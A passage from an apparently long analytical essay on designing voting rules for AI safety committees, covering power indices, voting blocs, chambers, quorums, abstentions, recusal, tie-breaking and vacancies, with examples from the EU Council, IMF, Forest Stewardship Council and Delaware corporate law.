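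Power also differs from success, which is how often a member gets the result they voted for. Hörner, Mayer and Napel (2025) explain the connection in *Successful Voting in Weighted Committees and Shareholder Meetings*. If all combinations of yes and no votes are equally likely, a member's success rate is one half plus half their absolute index. A succeeds about 81% of the time and D about 56%. A null member succeeds half the time by luck, so they may not notice from the results that their vote has no effect.

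### The Shapley–Shubik index

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a different measure in 1954. Imagine that the members join a coalition one at a time, in random order, until it has enough votes to win. The member who brings it to the threshold is pivotal. The Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all orders in which a given member is pivotal:

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!},$$

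where the sum covers every losing coalition $S$ that member $i$ would turn into a winning one, and $s$ is the number of members in $S$.

Four members can join in 24 orders. In the example, at a threshold of 6, A is pivotal in ten of them, B and C in six each, and D in two, which gives the same shares as the Banzhaf index. At a threshold of 7, A is pivotal in 14, B in six, and C and D in two each. A's share is then 58%, compared with 50% on the Banzhaf index. The difference arises because the Shapley–Shubik index counts being critical to the coalition of all four members more heavily, and only A, which has a veto, is critical to that coalition.

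The two indices can differ much more when one large member faces many small ones. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2026) considers a voter with 20% of the votes and 200 others who divide the rest equally. At a threshold of 50%, the large voter's Banzhaf share is almost 98%, but its Shapley–Shubik index is only about 25%. The Banzhaf index treats each vote as an independent coin flip, so the small voters nearly always split close to evenly and the large voter decides. The Shapley–Shubik index is equivalent to assuming that the small voters share the same unknown probability of voting yes, so they often decide the outcome without the large voter.

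Safety committee members who read the same test results will probably lean the same way, which favours the second assumption. But Petróczy cites work by Dennis Leech showing that the Shapley–Shubik index tends to underestimate the largest member's influence in real bodies with a few large shareholders and many small ones.

The indices also measure somewhat different things. Kovács and colleagues report that, according to Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover, the Banzhaf index measures influence over a decision, while the Shapley–Shubik index measures a member's expected share of a prize that the winners divide. A vote on releasing a model normally has no such prize, so the Banzhaf index seems the better default. It is sensible to calculate both, and to look for the reason if they rank the members differently.

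### Members who vote as a bloc

On a committee of five with one vote each, a member's vote decides a simple majority when the other four split 2–2, which happens in six of the 16 ways those four can vote, or 37.5%. If one party appoints three of the five and they always vote together, those three decide every vote and the other two are null members.

The three may settle their common position by a majority vote among themselves. Each of them then decides the outcome whenever the other two disagree, which is half the time. All three have more influence than they had as independent members, and the two outsiders have less. As with Anthropic's founders, a majority inside the bloc can now outvote everyone else, so here two people can outvote the other three.

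On the same committee, a bloc of two is critical 75% of the time, which is exactly the sum of its members' separate figures. Under any yes/no rule, when two members merge, their absolute index is the sum of their old ones, but the other members' power can rise or fall.

In the committee with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and a threshold of 6, suppose C and D agree always to vote together. The weights are then 4, 3 and 3, and any two of the three can win, so each has a Banzhaf share of one third. C and D's combined share was already one third, so it doesn't change. The agreement raises the share of B, who isn't in the bloc, from a quarter to a third, and lowers A's from 5/12 to a third.

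Comparing Banzhaf shares before and after a bloc forms can mislead. Kovács and colleagues calculate that France's and Germany's separate shares in today's EU Council add up to 22.3%, but that the pair would have only 18.4% if they always voted together. Their combined Shapley–Shubik index would rise from 31.7% to 41.1%. The pair's Banzhaf share would fall because the other states would be critical about 28% more often in total. Their combined absolute Banzhaf index, which measures their chance of deciding a vote, would stay the same. A drafter comparing a committee before and after a bloc forms should therefore use the absolute index.

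Proxies can create blocs too. FSC's *Rules of Procedure for the General Assembly 2025* (2025) let one member of the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber from responsibly managed forests, vote on behalf of up to five member organisations, but set no limit on how many individual members one person can represent. A drafter who allows proxies should probably cap the number that anyone can hold, or a few people could collect enough votes to form an unintended bloc.

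### Weighted votes on three or more options

Weights that make no difference to yes/no votes can matter a great deal when there are more than two options. *Weighted Committee Games* (Kurz, Mayer and Napel, 2017) describes three shareholders with 6, 5 and 2 million shares. In a yes/no vote decided by simple majority, any two can outvote the third, so all three have equal power. But if they choose among three candidates for chief executive by plurality, the largest shareholder's favourite wins whenever the other two disagree, by 6 to 5 to 2 if all three have different favourites.

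The same would happen if a safety committee with these weights chose by plurality between release, restricted release and hold. If each member is equally likely to favour any of the three, the two smaller members agree a third of the time, and the largest member decides in the other two-thirds of cases. The second member can change the result only if the first and third disagree, and then only by switching to or from the third member's favourite. The chance that a random switch by the second member changes the result is therefore $\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3}$, or about 0.44, and it is the same for the third member.

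In *Influence in Weighted Committees*, Kurz, Mayer and Napel (2019) generalise the Banzhaf index to measure how often a random change in a member's preferences changes the outcome, on a scale from 0 for a member who never affects the outcome to 1 for a member who decides alone. The next table gives their results for weights of 6, 5 and 3, which always produce the same plurality winners as 6, 5 and 2.

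| Voting rule | Weight 6 | Weight 5 | Weight 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes/no vote by simple majority | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Plurality, three options | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Run-off, three options | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Pairwise comparison, three options | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Borda rule, three options | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

Pairwise comparison keeps the three members equal in influence, because it decides between each pair of options by ordinary majority vote. This is another reason to prefer it for choosing among release, restricted release and hold. Plurality favours the largest member more as the number of options grows. With five options, the figures are 0.80, 0.32 and 0.32.

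The International Monetary Fund (IMF) shows how a charter can leave the rule for choosing among several candidates unclear. Its Executive Board chooses the Managing Director from a shortlist of up to three people "by a majority of the votes cast". Kurz and colleagues asked the IMF what this meant with three candidates and got no answer, so they simulated several interpretations. The United States, with 16.5% of the votes, had an influence score of 0.70 under plurality, 0.68 under pairwise comparison and 0.67 under a run-off. The order was reversed for every other member. These differences are much smaller than in the committee of three, because 24 directors vote and the United States has far more influence than any of the others under all three rules.

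Yes/no indices may be good enough for bodies like that. Hörner and colleagues studied the ten largest shareholders in each of the S&P 100 companies and found that these indices approximated success well even when votes had more than two options. The choice of voting method accounted for only 1–3% of a shareholder's success. But a safety committee with three or four weighted members is closer to the example with weights of 6, 5 and 3, where yes/no indices would not show the largest member's advantage.

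### Chambers and double majorities

A company may want its oversight board to represent several groups, such as employees, outside scientists and the public. Suppose each of these three groups has a chamber of five members, and a proposal needs a majority in every chamber. Three members of one chamber can block a proposal that the other 12 members support. If all 15 members vote by flipping a coin, each chamber approves half the time, so only one proposal in eight passes.

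This rule stops two chambers from imposing a decision on the third, which is usually the reason for having chambers. It also makes each member less likely to decide the outcome. A member's vote matters only if the other four in their chamber split evenly and both other chambers approve, which happens 9.4% of the time, compared with 20.9% on a single board of 15 under simple majority. If the company releases models unless the board objects, three members of one chamber who favour a release can stop the other 12 members from halting it.

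When chambers differ in size, as in the earlier example of two engineers and eight experts, each member of the smaller chamber has more power. With chambers of three, five and seven members, a member's chance of being critical is 12.5% in the smallest chamber, 9.4% in the middle one and 7.8% in the largest.

The Forest Stewardship Council has used chambers on a much larger scale. Its members belong to an environmental, a social or an economic chamber, and each chamber has a third of the total weight, however many members it has. FSC also divides each chamber's votes equally between members from the global North and South. The board has 12 directors, four from each chamber, according to FSC UK's *Global Governance & Staff*.

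A motion at the council's General Assembly needs a simple majority in every chamber and two-thirds of the votes overall. Abstentions don't count towards either. A motion with 60% support in each chamber fails because it falls short of two-thirds overall. If the chambers cast equal numbers of votes, a motion with 90% support in two chambers and 45% in the third has 75% overall but fails because it lacks a majority in the third. The Northern or Southern half of a single chamber, which has one-sixth of the total votes, can block a motion if its members all vote against it, since the other half alone isn't a majority.

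The overall two-thirds requirement would add little on a small board. With three chambers of five members, a proposal that wins a majority in each has at least nine votes, and two-thirds of 15 is ten. The extra requirement therefore rejects only proposals that win 3–2 in all three chambers.

Under the council's rules, a motion that passes has no "sustained opposition" and so counts as consensus. But a drafter who creates a chamber to defend an interest can't be sure that its members will vote for that interest. Earthsight's *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting*, a campaign group's account of an assembly in Bali, reports that a motion to allow certification of plantations that had replaced native forest won large majorities in all three chambers. Many environmental groups supported it more strongly than members of the economic chamber did.

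Weights also may not apply at every stage of a decision. Before the 2025 assembly, members of the council chose the order of policy motions in a survey that gave each participant an equal vote. Motions lapsed if the assembly didn't reach them. A chamber with many members could therefore have more say over which motions came to a vote than over whether they passed.

The EU Council uses a double majority instead of chambers. A proposal needs the support of at least 55% of the member states (currently 15 of 27), and those states must have at least 65% of the EU's population. A minority that blocks a proposal on population must include at least four states. The table compares the ways to block a proposal if every state votes.

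| Body | What a proposal needs | Who can block it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Board with three chambers of five | A majority in each chamber | Three of the 15 members |
| Forest Stewardship Council | A majority in each chamber, and two-thirds overall | Half of one chamber's votes, or just over a third of all votes |
| EU Council | 15 of 27 states, with 65% of the population | Any 13 states, or four states with more than 35% of the population |

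The 13 smallest states, which together have less than 10% of the population, can block a proposal. Germany and France can also block one if two small states join them. The rule therefore protects both large and small states, and the power indices reflect this.

| State | Share of population | Banzhaf share | Shapley–Shubik index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | 18.81% | 12.21% | 18.14% |
| Poland | 8.20% | 6.21% | 6.64% |
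| Hungary | 2.14% | 2.82% | 2.28% |
| Malta | 0.12% | 1.74% | 0.83% |

Kovács and colleagues also found a rare case in which the two indices rank members differently. If the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia always voted together, they would have more power than Germany on the Banzhaf index but less on the Shapley–Shubik index. They attribute this to the double majority. The four bring more states to a coalition while Germany brings more people, so a single ranking can't show which is stronger.

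Adding members to a body can increase the power of existing ones. If six countries in the Western Balkans joined the EU, its population would grow by only 3.9%, but a proposal would need 19 states instead of 15, and the smallest current members would gain power. The same can happen on a committee. With weights of 2, 2 and 1 and a two-thirds threshold, a proposal needs four of the five votes, and the third member is null. If a fourth member joins with one vote, two-thirds of the six votes is still four. Either large member can now pass a proposal with the two small ones, so the third member is no longer null.

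### Representatives of groups of unequal size

Suppose instead that board members represent groups of people that differ in size. Giving each member one vote seems unfair to the large groups, but weights proportional to size may give them too much power. Penrose proposed that a representative's voting power should be proportional to the square root of the group's size.

His argument has two steps. A person influences the board's decision only if their vote decides what their group wants, and the group's representative then decides the outcome. If everyone in a group of $n$ people votes by flipping a coin, the probability that one person decides the group's position is about

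$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}.$$

A person's chance of deciding their group's position is about 8% in a group of 100 people and 0.8% in a group of 10,000. The larger group has 100 times as many people, but each is a tenth as likely to decide its position. Its representative therefore needs ten times the voting power, not 100 times, for people in both groups to have equal influence.

Penrose's rule concerns voting power, and applying it to weights on a small board is a mistake. For example, suppose the representatives of three groups of 100, 400 and 900 people have weights equal to the square roots of those numbers, which are 10, 20 and 30. If a proposal needs more than half of the 60 votes, the largest group has a veto, because the other two have exactly 30 together. The Banzhaf shares are then 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, while Penrose's rule requires 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. With only three members, no weights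 and threshold can produce the required shares, because there are too few coalitions.

In a large body, a suitable threshold can bring power close to weight. Petróczy uses a 2009 result by O. Ruff, which sets the threshold as a share of all votes at

$$q = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}\right),$$

where $s_i$ is member $i$'s share of the weight. On the board with weights of 10, 20 and 30, the formula gives a threshold of 81%, or 49 votes. The smallest group's representative is then a null member. The formula is no substitute for listing the coalitions of a small board.

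Penrose's rule also assumes that people within a group vote independently. According to Petróczy, Claus Beisbart and Luc Bovens found that square-root weights are best when people in the same group have unrelated interests, whether the aim is to maximise total welfare or to equalise people's expected welfare. If everyone in a group has the same interests, maximising total welfare requires weights proportional to group size, while equalising expected welfare requires the same weight for every group.

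Members of a group on a stakeholder board are more likely to share interests, since that is usually why the group has its own representative, so the square-root rule seems hard to justify for these boards. The Forest Stewardship Council's equal chambers fit the egalitarian aim, although they give a member of a small chamber more weight than a member of a large one. A company that wants to count people equally could make weights proportional to group size, but would then have to check that the largest group was not a dictator.

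### Thresholds and constituencies at the IMF

Weights are often hard to change because they follow from a treaty or from how much money each member has contributed. The threshold may be easier to change. Petróczy tested this on the IMF's Board of Governors. Each of the 191 member countries has a governor on the board, and weights depend mainly on financial contributions. The IMF calls these contributions "quotas" and uses "voting power" to mean weight. Most decisions need 50% of the votes, and some important ones need 85%.

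| Country | Weight | Banzhaf share at 50% | Banzhaf share at 85% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 16.5% | 23.3% | 2.9% |
| Japan | 6.1% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Germany | 5.3% | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| India | 2.6% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| Norway | 0.8% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

At a 50% threshold, the United States has considerably more power than its weight suggests, and the other large members have slightly less. Petróczy calculated the indices for every threshold from 50% to 87% and found that power comes closest to weight at 58% or 59%, depending on how one measures the difference. At 58%, the United States has 16.93% of the power, almost exactly its weight. But only about 26% of all possible coalitions can then pass a proposal, compared with roughly half at 50%, so a body that adopts the fairer threshold will make fewer decisions.

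At the 85% threshold, the United States and Japan have the same Banzhaf share, but only the United States can block a proposal alone, because it has more than 15% of the votes. If countries vote at random, as the index assumes, a coalition with 85% of the votes is extremely rare and nearly always has only just enough, so losing Japan would defeat it as surely as losing the United States. In practice, proposals that need 85% usually come to a vote only after long negotiations. If all but one country have agreed by then, the remaining country can block the proposal only if it is the United States. A drafter should therefore check separately who has a veto.

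On the IMF's Executive Board, most countries are represented through one of 17 constituencies, each with one director who casts all its votes as a bloc. The Netherlands has 1.76% of the votes in the Board of Governors, but the constituency it led in Kurz and colleagues' study had 5.41%, more than Germany. Dennis and Robert Leech, whose work Petróczy reviews, criticised the system for giving small European countries such as Belgium and the Netherlands too much influence. The system may give a constituency's leading country a lot of influence and the other members very little.

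*Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide, 2025) models alliances at the IMF as it stood in March 2025 and concludes that they significantly change the distribution of power. The paper's index first treats each alliance as one player, then divides the alliance's power among its members. It counts only the winning coalitions with the fewest players, on the theory that winners don't want to share their gains with more partners than necessary.

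That theory suits parties forming a government better than a safety committee, because members who think a model is dangerous have no reason to turn away an extra supporter. In the example with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and a threshold of 6, the winning coalitions with the fewest members are A with B and A with C. Without alliances, the index gives A half of the power and B and C a quarter each. D gets nothing, although D's vote is necessary when A votes no and B and C vote yes.

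### Whether to take members' preferences into account

Critics object that these indices leave out members' preferences. Suppose the five members of a committee always line up in the same order, from the most cautious to the least. A release then passes by simple majority if and only if the third member supports it. That member decides every such vote, but the Banzhaf index gives all five equal power. Real votes also don't look much like coin flips. Hörner and colleagues found that about 81% of nearly 800 motions put to a qualified-majority vote in the EU Council between 2017 and 2024 would have passed even under unanimity.

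Some researchers have therefore built likely alliances into their indices. Petróczy reports that Fuad Aleskerov and colleagues used economic and regional ties between IMF members, and found that the Dutch-led constituency could have more power than the United States at high thresholds. Later work by the same group found that these ties mattered more as the threshold rose. These results might help predict the next vote, but they depend on which ties the researchers choose and how strongly they think those ties affect voting.

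The usual reply is that a voting rule should be judged before anyone knows the members' preferences. Kurz and colleagues say their figures measure how level a playing field the weights create, not who will have the most influence over the next decision. A charter normally outlasts the people who first serve under it and applies to questions nobody has thought of yet. If a company gave its most cautious member extra votes to balance four less cautious colleagues, the next person in that seat would inherit the votes, whatever their views.

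This reply is convincing when the question is whether the weights are fair, but it doesn't justify ignoring what a drafter does know. The drafter may not be able to predict members' preferences, but can see from the charter who appoints them. If one party fills three of five seats, treating the three as independent ignores the main risk, which is that they vote together. The drafter can calculate the indices once with all members independent and again with each appointer's members as a bloc. A committee of ten has only 1,024 possible coalitions, which fit easily in a spreadsheet.

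The EU's rule that a blocking minority needs at least four states shows why a rule with little effect on the indices may still matter. Kovács and colleagues leave it out of their calculations because it affects hardly any of the 134 million possible coalitions; an earlier study counted 19 that it affects. But without it, Germany, France and Italy could block a proposal alone, since they have 47% of the population, and an alliance of these three large founding members is much more likely than most other coalitions.

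Identifying vetoes and null members requires no assumptions about preferences. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can block a resolution however the others vote. Kurz and colleagues show that weights can express this rule by giving each permanent member seven votes and each of the other ten members one, with a threshold of 39. Luxembourg was a null member before 1973 because its vote could not have changed a result under any alliance or set of opinions. Vetoes and null members are the first things to look for in a proposed rule, because no choice of members can correct them.

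## Quorums, abstentions, recusals and ties

The indices of voting power assume that every member votes yes or no. On a real committee, some members are ill, abstain or have a conflict of interest, so the result can change even if nobody's opinion does. For example, a nine-member board might act by a majority of those present, with a quorum of five, and each member might independently have a 10% chance of missing a meeting. If the members are 5–4 in favour of releasing a model, the motion to release it fails about 29% of the time, mostly because one supporter is absent and the others tie 4–4. If they are 5–4 against, the motion passes about 6% of the time.

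### The fewest votes that can bind a board

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations. By default, Delaware Code's *Board of directors* makes a majority of the total number of directors a quorum and lets a majority of those present act for the board. If only five members of a nine-member board attend, they are a quorum, and three votes can bind the company. The bylaws can lower the quorum to a third of the directors, unless the certificate of incorporation rules this out. On the same board, three directors would then be a quorum and two votes would be enough. A nonstock corporation, the usual form for a non-profit, can go below a third if its certificate allows it.

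The same fractions apply to committees, but a committee's quorum is based on the number of directors serving on it, while a board's is based on the number of seats.

| Body | Default quorum | Fewest votes that can bind it | Lowest quorum allowed | Fewest votes that can bind it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Board or committee of nine, all seats filled | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Board of nine, six seats filled | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
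| Committee of nine, six seats filled | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

A board can lower a committee's quorum by an unpublished resolution, without amending the bylaws, so an outsider may not know that two members of a six-person safety committee can make its decisions.

When three votes can bind a nine-member board, the other six members are protected mainly by their right to attend. Every director is entitled to know when the board is meeting, and a court can invalidate what directors do at a secret or improperly announced meeting, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's ruling in *Applied Energetics, Inc. v. Farley* (Laster, 2020). A director who had notice but did not attend cannot object on those grounds.

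### How a quorum can reward absence

A higher quorum stops a few members from deciding alone, but it can give opponents a reason to stay away. Suppose a board of nine has a quorum of six, and five members support a proposal. The four opponents lose 5–4 if they attend, but if they all stay away, the board has no quorum and the proposal can't pass.

The boycott works only if all four take part. If one of them attends, the board has its quorum and the proposal passes 5–1. With a quorum of seven, three absentees are enough. Members can use the same tactic against a halt. If the company releases models unless the board objects, four members who want a release can defeat a 5–4 majority for halting it by staying away.

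On a nine-member board split 5–4, a quorum of five mostly prevents the opponents from blocking a vote by staying away, because the five supporters can meet by themselves. The opponents can still block the vote if a supporter is absent. For example, if one member of each side is ill, the remaining supporters would win 4–3, but the three remaining opponents can stay away and leave the meeting one member short of a quorum.

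Most of the evidence on whether people behave like this comes from referendums and laboratory votes. Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães (2008), in *Referendum Design, Quorum Rules and Turnout*, studied all the referendums held between 1970 and 2007 in countries now in the European Union. They found that a participation quorum, which requires a minimum turnout, raised abstention by more than ten percentage points, but found no such effect for an approval quorum, which requires a minimum number of votes in favour. However, countries choose their own quorum rules, and turnout figures don't record which side stayed at home.

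In *Experimental evidence that quorum rules discourage turnout and promote election boycotts*, Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg (2013) put 144 students into groups of nine and assigned each to favor or oppose a change. Voting cost money. When a vote needed four participants to be valid, opponents were over 40 percentage points more likely to boycott it. An opponent could hurt their own side by voting. If two people had voted for the change and one against, a second opponent's vote would complete the quorum and turn a certain win for the opponents into a tie, which the experimenters settled at random.

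The same researchers repeated the experiment with 216 students in *What are the best quorum rules?* (Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg, 2019). This time they gave everyone who voted a small reward to represent a sense of duty. They also included a rejection quorum, under which four votes against the change defeated it even if five people voted for it. They used the observed voting rates to calculate how often the change would win.

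| Preferences in the group | No quorum | At least 4 voters | At least 3 votes for | 4 votes against block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6–3 for change | 89% | 78% | 85% | 80% |
| 5–4 for change | 66% | 62% | 62% | 48% |
| 5–4 against change | 34% | 39% | 30% | 19% |
| 6–3 against change | 11% | 16% | 7% | 4% |

The participation quorum made a minority win more likely in every row. When a narrow majority was expected to favour the change, opponents' voting rate fell from 46% to 25%. Sometimes their absence defeated a change that most of the group wanted. But when opponents were the majority, the change could pass because some of them stayed away and the vote met the quorum anyway. The approval quorum slightly reduced the change's chance of winning in every row, and the rejection quorum reduced it more.

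Herrera and Mattozzi, in *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda*, disagree that the choice between participation and approval quorums matters. In their model, the two always lead to the same results, because either can discourage the side that favours the status quo from mobilising its voters. But the model is about parties mobilising an electorate, and a committee is more like nine people deciding individually whether to vote.

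Even the experiments are only a rough guide to a safety committee. Its members have a duty to attend and their absences are minuted, so boycotts are probably rarer than among anonymous students. But four colleagues can arrange a boycott by telephone, which the students couldn't do. Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães (2010), in *How quorum rules distort referendum outcomes*, also warn that quorum rules can compromise the secrecy of the vote. If opponents are expected to stay away, anyone who attends has more or less declared support.

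### Remedies for strategic absence

The most reliable remedy is to base the threshold on the total number of members. If a proposal needs five votes in favour on a board of nine, an opponent gains nothing by staying away instead of voting no. The charter must also drop the quorum of six, since opponents could otherwise still block a proposal by staying away. A separate quorum is unnecessary because no proposal can get five votes with fewer than five members present.

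Under this rule, a supporter's absence counts against the proposal. If members miss one meeting in ten, a proposal with exactly five supporters passes 59% of the time, compared with 71% under a majority of those present. A proposal with only four supporters never passes. The rule suits votes to approve a release, but it is worse for votes to halt one, because the absence of two cautious members could let the release go ahead.

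Another remedy is a lower quorum at a recalled meeting. If a board of nine misses its quorum of six, the chair calls a second meeting with a quorum of five, and the five supporters can act without their opponents. The quorum need not fall to the legal minimum of three, which would let two members decide. Recalling the meeting causes delay, and if the default is release, the model may be out before the board meets again. The charter should therefore suspend the release until that meeting.

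Remote attendance can help a board reach a quorum when members are away, but not when they boycott the meeting. In Delaware, directors who join by telephone or video count as present if everyone taking part can hear one another, unless the company's documents restrict this. The Fifth Circuit (2025), a US federal appeals court, similarly held that the Constitution's quorum clause doesn't require members of Congress to be physically present. Emailing a vote is different, because the member can't hear the discussion or answer questions. Directors can't send a proxy either. Laster cites the old reason that a director's colleagues are entitled to that director's own judgment. A safety committee may hesitate to discuss dangerous test results over a remote connection, in which case it needs secure rooms in more than one place.

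### What an abstention counts as

An abstaining member is present and entitled to vote but chooses neither side. A proposal with three votes for, two against and two abstentions passes if the rule requires a majority of votes cast, but fails if it requires a majority of members present.

If the two undecided members leave the room before the vote, the proposal also passes when the base is members present, by three votes out of five, provided that five is a quorum. Under this base, abstaining is in effect voting no, so a member who wants to stay neutral has to leave. The next table gives the effect under each base.

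| Base | Abstaining | Staying away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All members | Same as voting no | Same as voting no |
| Members present | Same as voting no | Neutral, unless the quorum fails |
| Votes cast | Neutral, but helps to make the quorum | Neutral, unless the quorum fails |

If the threshold is a share of the members present, abstaining on a motion to halt a release helps the release, just as a no vote does. A member who abstains because the evidence is unclear may not realise this. The chair can prevent the mistake by stating before each vote how abstentions will count.

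Votes cast is the only base for calculating a majority that lets members stay neutral without leaving the meeting, but it can let very few people decide. If five members are present and four abstain, one vote in favour passes the proposal. A Delaware company doesn't seem free to use this base for its board or committees, because its documents can require more than a majority of the directors present but not less. An advisory group or an outside oversight board could use it, and should then also set a minimum number of votes in favour.

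### Recusal for a conflict of interest

Recusal means a member stays out of a decision because of a conflict of interest. Abstention is usually the member's choice, whereas recusal should follow from a rule, and a recused member should normally stay out of the discussion as well as the vote. A charter must specify whether recused members still count towards the quorum and the base used to calculate the voting threshold.

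Delaware lets directors with an interest in a transaction count towards the quorum. A company can protect such a transaction from challenge by disclosing the interest and having a majority of the disinterested directors then serving approve it. On a board of nine with three interested directors, this takes four of the other six, even though three votes are enough for ordinary business. If most of the board has an interest, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must approve or recommend the transaction.

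These provisions cover dealings with directors, officers and businesses connected to them, so they may not apply to the release of a model. They also define an interest narrowly. A benefit that goes to stockholders as a whole doesn't count, so a director isn't conflicted merely because a release would raise the value of everyone's shares. Being appointed by someone with an interest doesn't by itself disqualify a director either. If a company wants members with large shareholdings to stay out of release votes, it has to put that rule in its charter.

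The US Supreme Court follows a stricter rule, under which recused justices don't count towards the quorum. In May 2025, five of the nine justices recused themselves from a copyright case against the journalist Ta-Nehisi Coates and others. That left four, and the court needs six for a quorum, according to CREW's *Five Supreme Court Justices recused from the same case*, which also notes that none of the five officially explained their recusal. Because the court lacked a quorum, a statute required it to affirm the lower court's ruling, as Bloomberg Government's *Five Justices Sit Out as Court Affirms Coates Copyright Win* (2025) reports.

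Suppose a safety board doesn't count recused members towards its quorum, and releases go ahead unless the board objects. If five of its nine members have a conflict, the other four can't form a quorum, and the company releases the model without a vote. Counting recused members towards the quorum avoids this, but it also matters whether they count in the total used to set the voting threshold. If four members recuse themselves and a proposal still needs five votes out of nine, the other five must be unanimous. If the charter excludes recused members from the total, three of the five are enough. The second rule seems better for most decisions, with a minimum of perhaps three votes so that one or two people never decide alone.

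Substitutes are another solution. In Delaware, the board can name alternate members in advance to replace absent or disqualified committee members. The bylaws can also let the members present appoint a replacement from the board by unanimous vote. Naming alternates in a fixed order is safer because nobody then picks a voter for a particular decision.

National Law Review's *Are Alternate Committee Members “Then Serving”?* raises the further question of whether alternates count when a committee calculates its quorum. For a committee of four with two alternates, the default quorum is three if the alternates don't count and four if they do. A drafter can avoid the question by stating the quorum as a number in the charter.

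### Breaking ties

Even-sized committees often tie when their members are divided. Four members who vote independently split 2–2 in 37.5% of votes if each is equally likely to vote yes or no, and in about 15% if each has an 80% chance of voting yes. This matters in practice because OpenAI's safety committee had four members until 2026.

A committee can resolve ties by giving the chair a casting vote, a second vote that breaks a tie. On a committee of four, this is equivalent to giving the chair two votes out of five and requiring three to pass a motion. The next table uses the absolute Banzhaf index, the chance that a member's vote changes the result if the others vote at random.

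| Rule for a committee of four | Result of a 2–2 split | Chair's index | Each other member's index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The default outcome applies | The proposal fails | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| The chair has a casting vote | The chair's side wins | 75% | 25% |
| The company adds a fifth member | The fifth member decides | 37.5% | 37.5% |

On a four-member board, a casting vote on top of an ordinary vote makes the chair three times as powerful as any other member. The casting vote matters much less if the chair votes only when the others tie, because the other three can't tie if they all vote.

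In a Delaware company, the certificate of incorporation can give a director extra votes, which also apply on committees unless the company's documents provide otherwise. The extra votes also seem to change the quorum, because references to a majority of the directors then mean a majority of their votes. If the chair of a four-member committee has two votes on every decision, the committee has five votes in total. The chair and one colleague hold three of these, enough for a quorum, and the chair can then outvote the colleague 2–1. A drafter who wants the extra vote only to break ties should state the quorum as a number of people.

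Adding a fifth member is fairer to the other members and brings in another opinion, but absences still cause some ties. If each member misses one meeting in ten and votes by flipping a coin, a committee of four with a quorum of three ties about 25% of the time, and a committee of five about 12%. Whoever appoints the fifth member also gains influence over the closest decisions.

Relying on the default when a vote is tied requires no extra procedure and leaves the members equal. The Supreme Court follows this approach. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Decisions Without a Majority* (2026) explains that when the justices divide equally, the lower court's decision stands but sets no binding precedent for other cases. A safety committee could likewise let a tied vote settle one release without setting a standard for the next. The Congressional Research Service also notes that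 with an even number of justices, more cases could depend on how the lower court ruled. Similarly, more releases would depend on the default if a safety committee had an even number of members.

When a release vote is tied, following the default is probably best if the default is to hold the model. A 2–2 split among equally accurate members leaves the odds that the model is safe unchanged, and a casting vote only counts the chair's opinion twice. A company that considers a wrong release much worse than a wrong hold should therefore hold the model, unless it was very likely to be safe before the vote. If the default is release, the same reasoning counts against following it, and the company should add a member or let a tied vote halt the release.

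### Vacancies

Empty seats make a board easier to obstruct, because the quorum is based on all seats, filled or not. If a nine-seat board has only six directors, five of them must still attend, so any two can stop a meeting by staying away. With four directors left, the board can do little except fill its vacancies. An appointer who leaves seats empty can therefore weaken a board without removing anyone.

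Laster describes an earlier case in which a company had ten board seats but only seven directors. Four of them met and issued 75,000 shares. The court held that the issue was invalid because four was a majority of the seven directors but not of the ten seats.

In the case before Laster, George Farley was the only director left on a board of three. He had asked several people to join him, and they had all refused. He then signed documents giving himself 25 million shares and a salary of $150,000 a year. The court held that he had no authority to do either. He couldn't form a quorum alone at a meeting, and acting by written consent also required enough directors for a quorum. He could have appointed a second director on his own. The court also held that it had the power to validate his decisions afterwards. A court's power to rule after the fact would do little for a safety board, because declaring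 a model's release invalid can't undo any harm the model has already done.

Committees have the opposite problem, because their quorum shrinks as members leave. Under the statute's wording, if a committee of three lost two members, the remaining one could act alone. But Laster treated the last member of Farley's two-member committee as unable to form a quorum. A charter can remove the doubt by suspending a safety committee's power to approve releases whenever it has fewer than, say, three members.

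### Urgent decisions between meetings

A committee that needs to act overnight may not have time to call a normal meeting. According to Schuett and colleagues, members of Meta's Oversight Board get at least eight weeks' notice of an in-person meeting and two days' notice of a remote one, with an exception to the two-day rule for imminent emergencies.

Written consent is faster than a meeting but harder to get, because a Delaware board or committee can act without a meeting only if every member agrees in writing or electronically. On a board of nine, a decision that three directors could make at a meeting needs all nine to consent by email, so one who doesn't answer can block it. Laster explains that the law makes this exception for decisions so clear that nobody needs to discuss them. A decision to approve a risky release usually does need discussion.

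Written consent may be more useful for halts that members agree on in advance. A director can sign a consent that takes effect when some event happens, up to 60 days later, and can revoke it before it takes effect. All the members of a safety committee could sign one ordering a halt if a particular test result comes in while they are away. Delaware also allows emergency bylaws under which whoever attends is a quorum, but an AI incident might not meet the legal definition of an emergency.

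For other urgent cases, a charter can let one or two members impose a short pause, which the full committee then confirms or lifts. Similarly, a single Supreme Court justice can rule on a request to pause a lower court's decision during an appeal, or refer the request to the full court. A low threshold is reasonable for a pause because a delayed release can still go ahead later, whereas a company can't recall a model once outsiders have copied it. To prevent one person from holding a model back indefinitely, the pause should end on a fixed date unless the committee renews it, and the same member shouldn't be able to impose another on the same model without new evidence.

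## How most members can lose most decisions

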